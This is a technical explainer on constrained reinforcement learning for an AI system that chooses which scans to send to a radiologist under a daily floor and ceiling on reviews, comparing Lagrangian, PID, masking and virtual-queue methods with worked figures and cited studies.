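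Zhang and colleagues give separate clipped terms for reward and cost, with a minimum in both. The minimum in the cost term is wrong for a ceiling on reviews. If other updates have made a review 30% more likely, the cost term is flat and no longer pushes the probability back down, but if they have made it 30% less likely, the term keeps pushing it down. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the maximum of the raw and clipped ratios for costs, which corrects this for actions with a positive cost advantage. The minimum is right for a floor, where more reviews are desirable. Combining the advantages first and clipping the result once avoids the choice between minimum and maximum.

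### Why one cost critic serves both limits

The floor is formally a second constraint, with a cost of −1 per review. It doesn't need a third critic, because that critic would predict the number of future reviews with a minus sign in front. FALCON uses the same cost estimate for both limits, and the multipliers determine its sign.

Training needs another critic only when the limits count different things. If the ceiling is in minutes and the floor is in reviews, each needs its own critic because neither total determines the other. Separate ceilings for two radiologists also need separate critics, because a review by one doesn't count toward the other's ceiling. A rule that requires three reviews in every 20 scans needs its own critic too, to predict the reviews in the rest of the current block of 20 rather than the rest of the shift.

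### How the multipliers move

After each set of shifts, the algorithm updates the multipliers by gradient ascent. If $\bar c$ is the share of scans that went to review and $\alpha$ is the step size, then

$$\lambda_u \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_u + \alpha(\bar c - d_u)\big), \qquad \lambda_l \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_l + \alpha(d_l - \bar c)\big).$$

FALCON starts both multipliers at 0.001 and uses a step size of 0.035. Suppose the untrained policy sends 80% of scans to review, when the ceiling is 65% and the floor is 55%. The ceiling's multiplier, $\lambda_u$, rises by $0.035 \times 0.15 = 0.00525$, to 0.00625. The floor's multiplier would fall by 0.00875, which would make it negative, so it stops at zero. If the share stayed at 80%, $\lambda_u$ would take 19 rounds to reach 0.10. The steps shrink as the policy improves, and at a share of 66% each round adds only 0.00035.

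The same step size would be far too large if the algorithm counted reviews instead of shares. With 80 reviews and a ceiling of 65, the first update would raise the multiplier by 0.525, more than a review could gain on even the hardest scans in the earlier example. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing constrained methods, also divides the limit by the episode length before updating the multiplier.

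Zhang and colleagues write the update as plain gradient ascent, which these figures assume, but they carry it out with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adam's first step is therefore about 0.035 whether the share is 80% or 66%. If the violation stayed constant, $\lambda_u$ would pass 0.10 after three rounds instead of 19. The multiplier responds faster to small violations but can also overshoot more easily.

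The multiplier update uses the measured share of reviews, not the cost critic's prediction, so $\lambda_u$ keeps rising as long as the measured share is above 65%. A biased critic can lead the policy to review the wrong scans, but it doesn't change the target.

### A penalty that disappears inside the band

The combined advantage above comes from the ordinary Lagrangian, which is linear in the number of reviews. FALCON's objective instead penalises only the amount outside the band:

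$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda_u \max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi) - d_u\big) - \lambda_l \max\big(0,\ d_l - J_c(\pi)\big).$$

This kind of penalty is called a hinge because of its shape. The table compares the two forms for a ceiling of 65% and a floor of 55%, with $\lambda_u = 0.10$, $\lambda_l = 0$ and a step size of 0.035.

| Share reviewed | Charge per review, linear | Charge per review, hinge | Change in $\lambda_u$, linear | Change in $\lambda_u$, hinge |
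|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0 | −0.00525 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0 | −0.00175 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.00175 | +0.00175 |

Under the linear form, the penalty still applies inside the band and shrinks only as the multiplier $\lambda_u$ falls. The policy can therefore settle at a binding ceiling once $\lambda_u$ equals the gain from the last review. Under the hinge form, the full penalty applies above the ceiling and disappears below it, so training can push the policy back and forth across the ceiling, in small steps if the policy changes slowly.

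The last column follows from the hinge objective. The gradient for $\lambda_u$ is the size of the violation, which is never negative, so the multiplier could only rise. This would do little harm with a hinge, because an oversized multiplier has no effect inside the band, but it would be a serious fault with the linear form, because a multiplier that rose early in training would keep discouraging reviews after the ceiling had stopped mattering.

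However, Zhang and colleagues state the linear update rule, so $\lambda_u$ does fall when the share is below the ceiling. With the hinge objective, the multiplier has no effect while the policy is inside the band, but it still shrinks. When the share next crosses the ceiling, the penalty may be too weak to bring it back down, and the share will then stay above the ceiling until the multiplier has recovered. Pairing the linear rule with the linear objective avoids this.

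Zhang and colleagues use the symbol $J_c$ both for the expected number of reviews and for the clipped average of cost advantages in the policy update, which can lead to a mistake when implementing the hinge formula. The clipped average is close to zero at the start of every round because advantages under the current policy cancel out. If it were used in the hinge formula, the policy would always appear to be below the floor and training would always encourage reviews. The measured share should determine which penalty applies, and the advantages should determine only how the policy changes in response.

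### One critic or two

An older method manages with a single critic. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, known as RCPO, subtract the cost from the reward at every step and train the critic on the result, $r - \lambda c$. They show that the value of this penalised reward is

$$V_\lambda(s) = V_r(s) - \lambda V_c(s),$$

so the one critic learns the combination directly. The method runs at three speeds. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest of all, so that each part has nearly settled before the next one moves.

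Tessler and colleagues designed RCPO to handle limits that a critic cannot learn step by step, such as a limit on an average. RCPO trains the critic and policy with a discounted cost in place of the true constraint, but updates the multiplier from samples of the true constraint. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that had to find a short path while keeping its chance of hitting a rock below 1% in one test and 50% in another. RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method that used whole-episode totals without the penalised critic. The result supports using a critic that accounts for cost, but the comparison did not include a method with separate critics for reward and cost.

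The main argument for two critics is that neither depends on the multiplier. Suppose 45 correct labels and 30 reviews remain in expectation. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a single critic should predict 43.5. If the multiplier rises to 0.10, the correct prediction becomes 42.0, although neither the policy nor the scans have changed. The critic is then wrong by 1.5 until it has relearned. Two critics would still predict 45 and 30, and the algorithm could combine them with the new multiplier at once. The practical gain may be modest, since an error that is the same for both actions does not change which one is ranked higher. Such an error mostly makes learning noisier rather than making the policy wrong. RCPO also limits the problem by changing its multiplier slowly.

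The two critics can also use different discount factors, so the hospital could discount future rewards but count every future review in full. Discounting in the cost critic does less damage than discounting in the limit itself, because a review always has a cost of 1 when the system chooses it, even at the end of the day. The discount only reduces the weight of that review's effect on later reviews.

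*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) uses two critics that count different future events to train a simulated spacecraft to dock without breaking safety rules. The training method enforces the rules by cutting off part of the future reward after each violation. The rules are strictest close to the dock, so the spacecraft learned to hover outside. Arora and colleagues added a second critic that predicts time spent correctly docked and ignores the cut-offs. On a simulated small satellite, the share of completed dockings rose from zero to 79.4%, while compliance with the rules fell from 97.1% to 94.5%. The second critic also introduced a new signal, so the improvement cannot be credited to separating the critics alone.

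With an undiscounted cost critic, the hospital can also forecast how many reviews a radiologist will do in a day. If the radiologist has done 30 reviews after 40 scans and the critic predicts 38 more, the expected total is 68, which exceeds the ceiling of 65. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the later reviews evenly spread, the forecast would be only about 59. A single critic that predicts the penalised value cannot provide this forecast, because its output cannot be split into labels and reviews.

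Despite these benefits, a second critic adds a second source of error, which the multiplier scales. Suppose the estimated reward advantage is typically off by 0.04 and the cost advantage by 0.3. If the errors are independent, the combined advantage is off by about 0.05 when $\lambda = 0.10$, enough to hide a true value of −0.03, and by about 0.10 when $\lambda = 0.30$. The cost error is likely to be small for reviews, because most of a review's cost advantage comes from the policy's own probabilities and only the effect on later reviews needs estimating. The problem is worse in robotics, where a cost may be an unforeseen collision.

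Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, train two cost critics and use the higher of their two estimates to avoid underestimating the danger. A hospital with both a maximum and a minimum number of reviews could not use this method unchanged, because overestimating future reviews helps it stay below the maximum but makes it more likely to fall short of the minimum. Dawood and colleagues also object to balancing reward and cost within one policy, because the two goals conflict. They let the policy pursue reward alone and train a separate network to weaken risky movements. This solution does not carry over directly to review decisions, because a robot can make a movement with less force, while a system must either send a scan to a radiologist or not.

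The critics can share some of their layers. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a paper on power grid control, the reward and cost critics share the layers that process the state, so those layers have to extract features useful for both. FALCON does the same. Its two predictions have much in common, since both depend on the workload and the number of scans remaining, and both lie between 0 and the length of the shift. Sharing is riskier when one quantity is much larger than the other, because the larger quantity's errors then dominate the training of the shared layers.

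### Putting reward and cost on the same scale

PPO software commonly rescales advantages to have a standard deviation of 1. With two critics, the programmer can rescale each advantage separately or combine them first. *BCPPO* (2026), a PPO method that adds a penalty where several cost critics disagree, rescales the reward and cost advantages separately so that large rewards do not make the cost advantages negligible.

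*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with combining the reward and constraint terms before rescaling them. The standard deviation of the mixture depends on the multipliers, so raising the multiplier for one constraint also changes the effective weight of the reward and of every other constraint. In a small grid world where an agent was allowed to step on lava or run low on battery 1% of the time, combining first drove both rates almost to zero, although the learned multipliers were small. Rescaling first let the agent use the allowance. A hospital system with the same fault would stay well below its review ceiling and leave available reviews unused.

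After the reward and cost advantages are rescaled separately, the multiplier no longer equals the penalty for a review in correct labels. Suppose the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the cost advantages one of 0.5. The review with advantages of 0.06 and 0.9 then scores $0.2 - 0.10 \times 1.8 = 0.02$, so it becomes more likely, whereas without rescaling it scored −0.03. The multiplier of 0.10 now imposes a penalty of only $0.10 \times 0.3/0.5 = 0.06$ correct labels. Training can still meet the ceiling, because the multiplier keeps rising until it does. But a manager who wants to use the multiplier to decide whether to buy more of the radiologist's time must first undo the rescaling.

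Girgis and colleagues' method has no critic. It comes from language model training, where an algorithm can sample several answers to the same question and score each against the group's average. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian on school mathematics problems, with correctness among the constraints. Their method got 71.2% right with the smallest model, against 60.4% for PPO-Lagrangian, and 80.2% against 64.2% with the middle one. With the largest, PPO-Lagrangian was slightly ahead, at 89.1% against 88.7%. In a driving test, their method scored higher than PPO-Lagrangian on real scenes but lower on synthetic ones.

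A simulator could produce such a group for the hospital by replaying the same 100 scans with different random choices. But the algorithm would give every choice in a replay the same score, so it would again be judging 100 decisions by one total. A critic is probably more useful over a long shift than on a single mathematics problem.

### Checking the limit at every update

PPO-Lagrangian raises the penalty after the policy exceeds a limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, tries to prevent the violation. At each update, it searches a *trust region*, a set of policies close to the current one, for the best policy whose predicted cost stays within the limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), CPO shortens an update that would raise the cost too far or moves it to the nearest acceptable one.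 If the reviewed share were 64% and the ceiling 65%, CPO would accept an update only if the predicted increase was at most one percentage point.

CPO makes this prediction from the cost advantages, so it depends more heavily on its cost critic than PPO-Lagrangian does. An error in the critic can let through an update that breaks the limit, and CPO has no multiplier built up over earlier updates to correct the violation. CPO also needs information about the curvature of the objective, which Arora and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. A later method, FOCOPS, approximates the same kind of update with ordinary gradients.

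Tomilin and colleagues compared several of these methods on eight robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs for each combination. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25. The last column shows in how many of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty each method had the highest reward among the safe methods.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe | Best safe result |
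|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed weight of 1 | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Separate cost critic and learned multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region with ordinary gradients | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the limit is broken | 71% | 8 |

PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in one setting, with a cost of 25.3, while PPOCost exceeded it in twelve, with a cost as high as 418. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, PPOCost has neither a learned multiplier nor a cost critic. RCPO, which has a learned multiplier but only one critic, would have helped separate the effects of these two differences, but Tomilin and colleagues did not include it. Their tasks also had only upper limits, so the results don't show how well a method keeps to a lower limit.

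The tutorial for Pearl, a reinforcement learning library from Meta, shows a hybrid of the two designs, with an RCPO-style multiplier and a separate cost critic. In a single run with a simulated running robot, the constrained algorithm ended with a cost per episode of 419, compared with 813 for the same algorithm without a constraint, and its reward was also higher. Its cost was about 0.42 per step, still slightly above the limit of 0.4. The tutorial's formula for the penalised reward has a plus sign before the multiplier where it should have a minus sign, and as printed it would reward the robot for incurring costs.

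PPO-Lagrangian's low rewards in the robot tests were partly due to its clipping range $\epsilon$, a setting unrelated to constraints. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced $\epsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.1 on a task in which the robot pushes a block past hazards, the reward rose from 25 to 81 while the cost stayed just under the limit. At 0.2, the value FALCON uses, the reward was 75 and the cost 25.1. Changing the multiplier's step size by a factor of ten had a much smaller effect on the same task.

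## Why limits are missed and how to enforce them in every shift

A policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian can still send too many or too few scans to review, either because training has not converged or because the policy meets the limits on average but not in every shift. More training may help with the first problem but not the second, so a hospital that needs 55 to 65 reviews every day has to enforce the limits directly.

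### Multipliers that overshoot

The ceiling's multiplier keeps rising while the policy reviews more scans than the ceiling allows, and the policy takes time to respond. In the invented shift with 20 hard, 30 medium and 50 easy scans, reviewing a medium scan adds 0.10 correct labels. Suppose the ceiling is 35 reviews, the policy starts by reviewing all 50 hard and medium scans, and the multiplier starts at zero with FALCON's step size of 0.035. Suppose also that the share of scans reviewed changes each round by 0.10 minus the multiplier, so it falls when the multiplier is above 0.10 and rises when it is below.

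For 19 rounds nothing changes, because the multiplier is still below 0.10. The share then starts to fall and reaches 35% in round 27. By then the multiplier is 0.128, so the policy keeps dropping medium scans until, about eight rounds later, it reviews only the 20 hard ones. The multiplier is now back near 0.10 and still falling, and the policy starts reviewing medium scans again. The number of reviews swings between 20 and 50 indefinitely, so the policy the hospital receives depends on when training stops. Real scans vary more smoothly, which dampens the swings.

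Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, took a remedy from control engineering. The usual multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. A PID controller adds a term proportional to the current violation and another for its rate of change (the derivative). For a ceiling on the share of reviews $\bar c$, this gives

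$$I \leftarrow \max(0,\ I + \bar c - d_u), \qquad \lambda_u = \max\big(0,\ K_I I + K_P(\bar c - d_u) + K_D \max(0,\ \bar c - \bar c_{\text{prev}})\big).$$

With $K_I = 0.035$, $K_P = 0.3$ and no derivative term, the policy in the example starts to cut reviews in round 11 instead of round 20. It comes within one review of the ceiling by round 28 and stays there. The proportional part of the charge shrinks along with the violation, so little excess charge remains when the share reaches 35%. A floor needs the same formula with the signs reversed, so that the derivative term responds to falls in the number of reviews.

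The added terms also respond to noise. Chance moves the share in a single shift by about five percentage points, which changes the charge by 0.015 when $K_P$ is 0.3. Averaging over ten shifts reduces this change to about 0.005. The derivative term is even more sensitive to noise because it depends on the difference between two noisy measurements.

Theorists often avoid swings by averaging over the whole of training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) analyses an algorithm that returns a mixture of all the policies it has used. If the hospital drew one of the swinging policies at random for each shift, it would average 35 reviews per shift, but only about a fifth of shifts would have between 30 and 40.

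### Errors in the estimated cost

In PPO-Lagrangian, a biased cost critic mainly affects which scans go to review, because the multiplier responds to the measured share. Methods that turn a limit on the total into a limit on each decision depend more heavily on the estimate. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, argue that such estimates make policies either too aggressive or too conservative. They add the cost so far to the state and penalise only the episodes that break the limit. For an episode with reward $R$ and total cost $D$, the training signal is

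$$\tilde R = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } D \le d_u, \\ R - \lambda D & \text{if } D > d_u. \end{cases}$$

With a ceiling of 65 and $\lambda = 0.05$, a shift with 65 reviews has no penalty, and a shift with 66 has a penalty equal to 3.3 correct labels ($0.05 \times 66$). A gentler version penalizes only the excess, so the penalty for 66 reviews is 0.05. In both versions, a larger $\lambda$ makes violations rarer without discouraging the first 65 reviews, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian penalty discourages every review.

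Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three routes and a cost limit of 4. Two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The policy must take each route at least 10% of the time. An ordinary penalty first brings the average cost under the limit at $\lambda = 2.6$, while their penalty does so at $\lambda = 1.1$. Both then produce the same policy, which takes the third route 80% of the time and earns 4 on average. A policy that took the third route only half the time would earn 5.5 and still meet the average limit, but neither penalty produces it because both switch directly from mostly higher-cost routes to mostly the third route.

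### Random in training, fixed in use

The number of reviews per shift still varies by chance when the multiplier has settled and the critic is accurate. The coin-flipping policy that averages 60 reviews falls outside the band of 55 to 65 in about 26% of shifts. The multiplier doesn't prevent this because it applies the same penalty to a review at a workload of 40 as at 64. The variation also makes compliance slow to check. With a standard deviation of 4.9 reviews per shift, the hospital would need about 92 shifts to measure the average to within one review with 95% confidence.

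Another error can arise after training. PPO samples actions from the policy's probabilities, but engineers often switch to always choosing the most likely action in deployment, to make decisions reproducible. The coin-flipping policy sends each scan to review with probability 0.6, so after the switch it would send all 100. A policy that reviews every hard scan and 45% of medium ones averages 33.5 reviews, but after the switch it would make only 20. If it reviewed 55% of medium scans instead, the switch would raise its total to 50.

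The hospital can keep the random choices, or it can measure how many scans pass different cut-offs and pick the one that gives the right share. A cut-off fails when many scans have the same probability, as the medium ones do here, and the hospital then needs a counter. McMahan and Zhu prove that under a hard limit, which must hold at every moment of every shift, some non-random policy does at least as well as any random one.

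### Why a narrow band needs more data

Liu and colleagues calculate how many episodes an algorithm needs to learn a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the expected cost may exceed its limit by up to $\varepsilon$, the number grows in proportion to

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of the episode. If the expected cost may not exceed the limit at all, it grows in proportion to

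$$\frac{S A H^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the slack, the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. Both formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors. The second is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$. "No violation" means that the average over shifts stays within the limit, so individual shifts can still exceed it.

| Limits in a shift of 100 scans | Slack | Factor $H^2/\zeta^2$ |
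|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 65, no floor | 65 | 2.4 |
| 55 to 65 | 5 | 400 |
| 59 to 61 | 1 | 10,000 |

A policy that never asks for a review has a slack of 65 if the only limit is a ceiling. Once a floor is added, no policy can be more than five reviews inside both limits. The theorem covers a single limit, so the last two rows are an extrapolation.

The factor comes from a safety margin. An algorithm with limited data cannot know a policy's expected cost exactly, so it aims for a limit that is stricter by some amount $\Delta$. In the worst case, this sacrifices up to $H\Delta/\zeta$ of reward. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon/2$, the algorithm can afford a margin of only

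$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta \varepsilon}{2H}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a slack of 5, the margin is 0.025 reviews. The algorithm must therefore estimate the average about 20 times more precisely than if it could be off by half a review, which takes about 400 times as much data.

This worst case is much harsher than the hospital's problem. The theorem allows for a loss of ten correct labels when a limit with a slack of 5 tightens by half a review, but in the invented shift, half a review never adds more than 0.15 correct labels. The hospital can therefore train with a band of 56 to 64 and accept the small loss. The formulas are also of little use for absolute numbers. For three kinds of scan and 101 possible workloads, even the first formula gives about 600 million shifts.

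### Counting interventions or charging for them

In an early study, Tan and colleagues compared a counted budget, a fixed penalty and an adaptive penalty. The human and AI roles were the reverse of the hospital's. A simulated person flew a lunar lander or played *Super Mario Bros.*, and the limit applied to how often an AI assistant could override the person's controls.

The counted budget was a hard limit. The assistant's state included the number of overrides left, and once that number reached zero, the game ignored further overrides. The fixed penalty subtracted a set amount from the reward for each override. The adaptive penalty rose when the assistant intervened more often than a requested rate and fell when it intervened less often. Tan and colleagues trained ten assistants for each setting and tested each one over 100 games.

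The fixed penalty gave the best results for the number of overrides, including near-optimal scores in *Mario* with overrides on 21% of steps, but someone had to choose the penalty by hand. With the budget, overrides never exceeded the limit, but scores were lower. The budget did worst with a "laggy" pilot who had an 80% chance of repeating the previous action. This pilot took far longer to finish, so a fixed number of overrides had to cover many more steps. A hospital with shifts of varying length would face the same problem if it fixed the number of reviews instead of the share of decisions reviewed.

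With the adaptive penalty, the assistants often exceeded low requested rates of intervention. Even at requested rates of 0, 10% and 20%, they intervened enough to raise the score well above the unassisted pilot's. Tan and colleagues explain that an assistant still intervenes when the benefit exceeds the penalty. This explanation is incomplete, because an adaptive penalty should keep rising until the benefit no longer exceeds it. The penalty had probably not risen far enough when training ended. The assistants also learned from up to 50,000 stored past steps, and if those records included the penalties that applied at the time, part of what the assistants learned was out of date. A requested rate of zero is also hard to meet because even one intervention exceeds it.

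### Overrides in control experiments

More recent comparisons come from automatic control, not human review. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers for a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small drone. Each controller chose what force to apply and how long to wait before its next update. A safety layer predicted the next state and switched to a backup controller if the system was about to tip too far. For comparison, the researchers replaced the switch with a Lagrangian penalty on the same predicted danger.

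The hard override had no violations by construction. With the penalty, the best saved version of the drone's controller had a violation rate of 35.40%. Across the three systems, the time between updates was 21% to 52% shorter with the penalty. The final versions were worse, and on the pendulum their violation rate averaged 43.49% with a standard deviation of 48.55 points, so the outcome depended heavily on the training run.

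On a more complex drone with 12 state variables, however, a Lagrangian method with a different learning algorithm had no violations and slightly longer intervals than the method with the override. The algorithm used for the simpler systems always takes the action with the highest score, except when exploring, so it cannot settle on a mixture of two actions.

In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues enforced budgets with a mask that removes any action the remaining budget cannot cover. When the task was to restock a warehouse over 100 periods, PPO met 98.6% of demand with the mask. With a Lagrangian penalty instead, it met 61.5% and made about 40% fewer interventions, because the penalty discouraged interventions that the task needed. In a hospital that requires a minimum number of reviews, making too few would also break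 a limit.

Such comparisons can easily mislead. In a second task, insulin dosing for a simulated patient, Lagrangian PPO kept blood sugar in the healthy range 11.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% for Mguni and colleagues' own masked method. But PPO with the mask reached only 12.6%. They attribute the gap mostly to the learning algorithm, since PPO had made about 100 policy updates and the better methods about 195,000.

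### Masking reviews

The hospital can enforce both of its limits with a mask if it knows the number of scans $T$ in advance. When scan $t$ arrives at workload $\rho_t$, the mask applies two rules:

- If $\rho_t = d_u$, the AI must label the scan.
- If $d_l - \rho_t = T - t + 1$, the scan must go to review.

The right-hand side of the second rule is the number of scans left, including the current one. The two rules never conflict if the floor is no higher than the ceiling, because the floor has already been met when the number of reviews reaches the ceiling. When neither rule applies, the policy determines the action.

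The mask changes very few decisions when a policy already averages the right number of reviews. With the coin-flipping policy, the ceiling would remove an average of 0.4 reviews per shift and the floor would add 0.4, so the mask would alter fewer than one decision in 100. Masking therefore reduces accuracy only slightly here, and it ensures that a limit that otherwise fails in a quarter of shifts always holds.

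The mask does more harm when the policy has fallen far behind. If the floor is 55 reviews and only 25 have been done after 70 of 100 scans, the system must send all 30 remaining scans to the radiologist and can no longer choose among them. In the invented shift with a radiologist who never tires, choosing the first 25 reviews well and then sending every remaining scan gives about 90.8 correct labels, compared with about 92.3 when the 55 reviews go to the most useful scans across the whole shift.

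A tired radiologist would find the rush harder than these figures suggest. The fatigue model counts reviews but leaves out rest, so its example reviewer would average 84% accuracy over those 30 reviews at any pace. A real person would go through the last third of the shift without a pause between cases. The rush may also pressure the radiologist to answer quickly, and evidence from baggage screeners suggests that performance declines more at high rates of work.

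A floor that rises during the shift prevents most of this. The hospital could require the count to fall no more than five reviews behind an even pace toward 55. After 70 scans the radiologist would then have done at least 34 reviews, and at most 21 of the last 30 scans would be compulsory. The mask works the same way with this floor.

Training should include the mask so that the policy learns the effects of using up its reviews early or putting them off. When Haroon and colleagues trained controllers with the same learning algorithm but without the safety layer, the time between updates fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84.

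If the hospital doesn't know how many scans will come, the ceiling rule still works but the floor rule does not. The safe choice is to set $T$ to the smallest plausible number of scans. If at least 90 scans always arrive, the system starts compulsory reviews early enough to reach 55 by the ninetieth scan. On days with more scans, some of those reviews turn out to have been unnecessary.

### Planning around a hard limit

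A mask keeps the policy within the limits but doesn't ensure that it makes good use of its reviews. McMahan and Zhu's theory of *anytime constraints*, limits that must hold at every step of every shift, addresses how to use reviews well. Their method starts at the beginning of the episode and lists every combination of situation and running total that the system can reach without risking a violation. It then removes the actions that could break the budget and solves the rest as an ordinary MDP. With three kinds of scan, 100 positions in the shift and workloads from 0 to 65, the list has at most 19,800 entries, so a computer can find the best policy exactly by working backwards from the end of the shift.

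A small change to a hard limit can have a larger effect than the same change to an average limit. Lowering an average ceiling from 65 to 64.9 reviews changes the best result slightly, but lowering a hard ceiling by the same amount reduces the maximum to 64 reviews. McMahan and Zhu prove that with hard limits on two or more resources, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard in general. The band on reviews avoids this difficulty because one count determines whether both limits hold. Separate limits on the minutes of two radiologists might not avoid it.

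### Virtual queues

The hospital can also control the number of reviews with a running correction that needs neither a multiplier from training nor a known $T$. Wu and colleagues use *virtual queues*, which are counters that record how far each agent is ahead of its target share. If agent $a$ should receive a share $\alpha_a$ of the cases, its queue changes after each case according to

$$Q_{t+1,a} = \max\big(0,\ Q_{t,a} + I_{t,a} - \alpha_a\big),$$

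where $I_{t,a}$ is 1 if the agent got the case and 0 otherwise. The next case goes to the agent with the highest value of

$$\mu_a(x_t) - \eta\, Q_{t,a},$$

where $\mu_a$ is the estimated chance that the agent is right and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. The term $\eta Q_{t,a}$ takes the place of the constant price in the threshold rule.

For a radiologist with a target of 60%, every review adds 0.4 to the queue and every scan the AI labels removes 0.6, down to a minimum of zero. Wu and colleagues describe the targets as long-run shares, but the queues also limit reviews within each shift. If the queues start at zero and $\eta$ is 0.5, as in most of the experiments, the two formulas imply that every shift of 100 scans has between 57 and 62 reviews, whatever the estimated accuracies. The reviews are also spread fairly evenly through the shift.

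A correction this strong leaves the policy less freedom to choose scans. One review at the start of a shift lowers the radiologist's score by 0.2, which is more than the gain from reviewing a medium scan. Wu and colleagues prove that the queues reduce the total reward by at most $\eta T$ compared with the best policy, apart from the reward lost while learning the accuracies. At $\eta = 0.5$ this bound is 50 labels per shift, which guarantees almost nothing. At $\eta = 0.05$ it is five labels, but the guaranteed range for the number of reviews becomes much wider than the hospital's band. Combining a weak queue with a mask would leave the policy more choice and still enforce the limits.

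The hospital must also decide whether to reset the queues overnight. If it does not, a busy Monday leads to fewer reviews on Tuesday, which suits a weekly budget but not a daily limit.

### Limits that can change without retraining

A policy trained for 55 to 65 reviews cannot adjust if the radiologist must leave early and can do only 40. The mask would enforce the new ceiling, but the policy would use up its reviews too soon. One solution is to make the limits an input to the policy and vary them during training.

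Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. The budgets covered the models' own steps, tokens or calls to other software, not human reviews. At every turn, the prompt stated the total budget and how much was left. Even with this information, the untrained models completed only 37% and 19% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps. Training with penalties for exceeding the budget improved both success and compliance, though no method complied perfectly. On the main benchmark, the improvement extended to budgets that had not occurred in training.

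The training has to treat each budget separately. Lamb and colleagues point out that if one limit covers all budgets together, a policy can exceed the tight ones and offset this by staying under the generous ones. A hospital that trained with ceilings of 30 and 60 in equal proportion might get a policy that makes 45 reviews in every shift. This would meet the average limit, but half the shifts would exceed their ceiling by 15. Two of their methods therefore learn a separate penalty weight for each budget.

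They also compared ways of handling attempts that exceeded the limit during training. Stopping an attempt at the limit left the models an average of 7.56 percentage points behind the best method in within-budget success. Letting the attempt continue but giving it no reward reduced the gap to 3.33 points. Setting the reward to −1 generally gave the best compliance, but the gap was 6.00 points, perhaps because the models became too cautious near the limit.

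The poor result for cut-offs seems to contradict Haroon and colleagues, who found that training with the override helped. The results probably differ because a cut-off leaves a language model's task unfinished, so the model learns nothing from the rest of it. A mask on reviews doesn't end the shift, because the AI labels the remaining scans, so the hospital's case is closer to the override. The hospital could combine a mask with a policy that takes the day's ceiling, floor and workload as inputs.

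### When random reviews do as well

Keeping to a limit is useful only if the system picks the right cases, and a policy's choices may be no better than random. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube with occasional help from a simulated expert. Their method, SPARQ, asks for help when the robot's progress stalls or reverses. After each request, it waits a set number of steps before asking again, and it stops asking when a fixed budget runs out.

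| Method | Success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 0% |
| Help at random times | 100% | 12.6% |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% |
| Help at every step | 100% | 26.6% |

Random requests did as well as SPARQ when the request rates were similar. Muraleedharan and J H explain that the task was simple, so help was about equally useful at many different moments. They still see an advantage in SPARQ's steadier rate of requests, which avoids bursts that could tire a person. The waiting period would also be useful in a hospital to guarantee gaps between reviews.

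The experiment covers one simulated task, and its requests were made during training, whereas the hospital's reviews continue for as long as the system is in use. Still, random selection at the same rate is an easy comparison to run for any deferral system. In the invented shift, the best 35 reviews give 5.2 more correct labels than 35 random ones. If a trained policy did no better than random selection, its choice of scans would add nothing, even if it met all its limits.

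## The FALCON experiments with simulated tired experts

Zhang and colleagues tested the full design in one system, FALCON, which has a state that includes the workload, a floor and a ceiling on reviews, and separate critics for reward and cost. FALCON was more accurate than four earlier deferral systems on each of four sets of images. However, a simulated expert did every review, and the simulation is simple enough that much of FALCON's lead probably has little to do with planning around fatigue.

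### The network and the simulated shifts

Zhang and colleagues first train FALCON's image classifier, a version of the standard network ResNet-18. The deferral network then learns when to use the classifier's labels. The deferral network combines image features with the workload and has separate outputs for the policy, the future reward and the future cost. Four S5 (simplified structured state space sequence) layers between the inputs and outputs carry a summary of earlier images.

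Zhang and colleagues chose S5 layers because a shift can be hundreds of cases long. Older recurrent networks have trouble learning from events that far back, and a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length. The computation in S5 layers grows only linearly.

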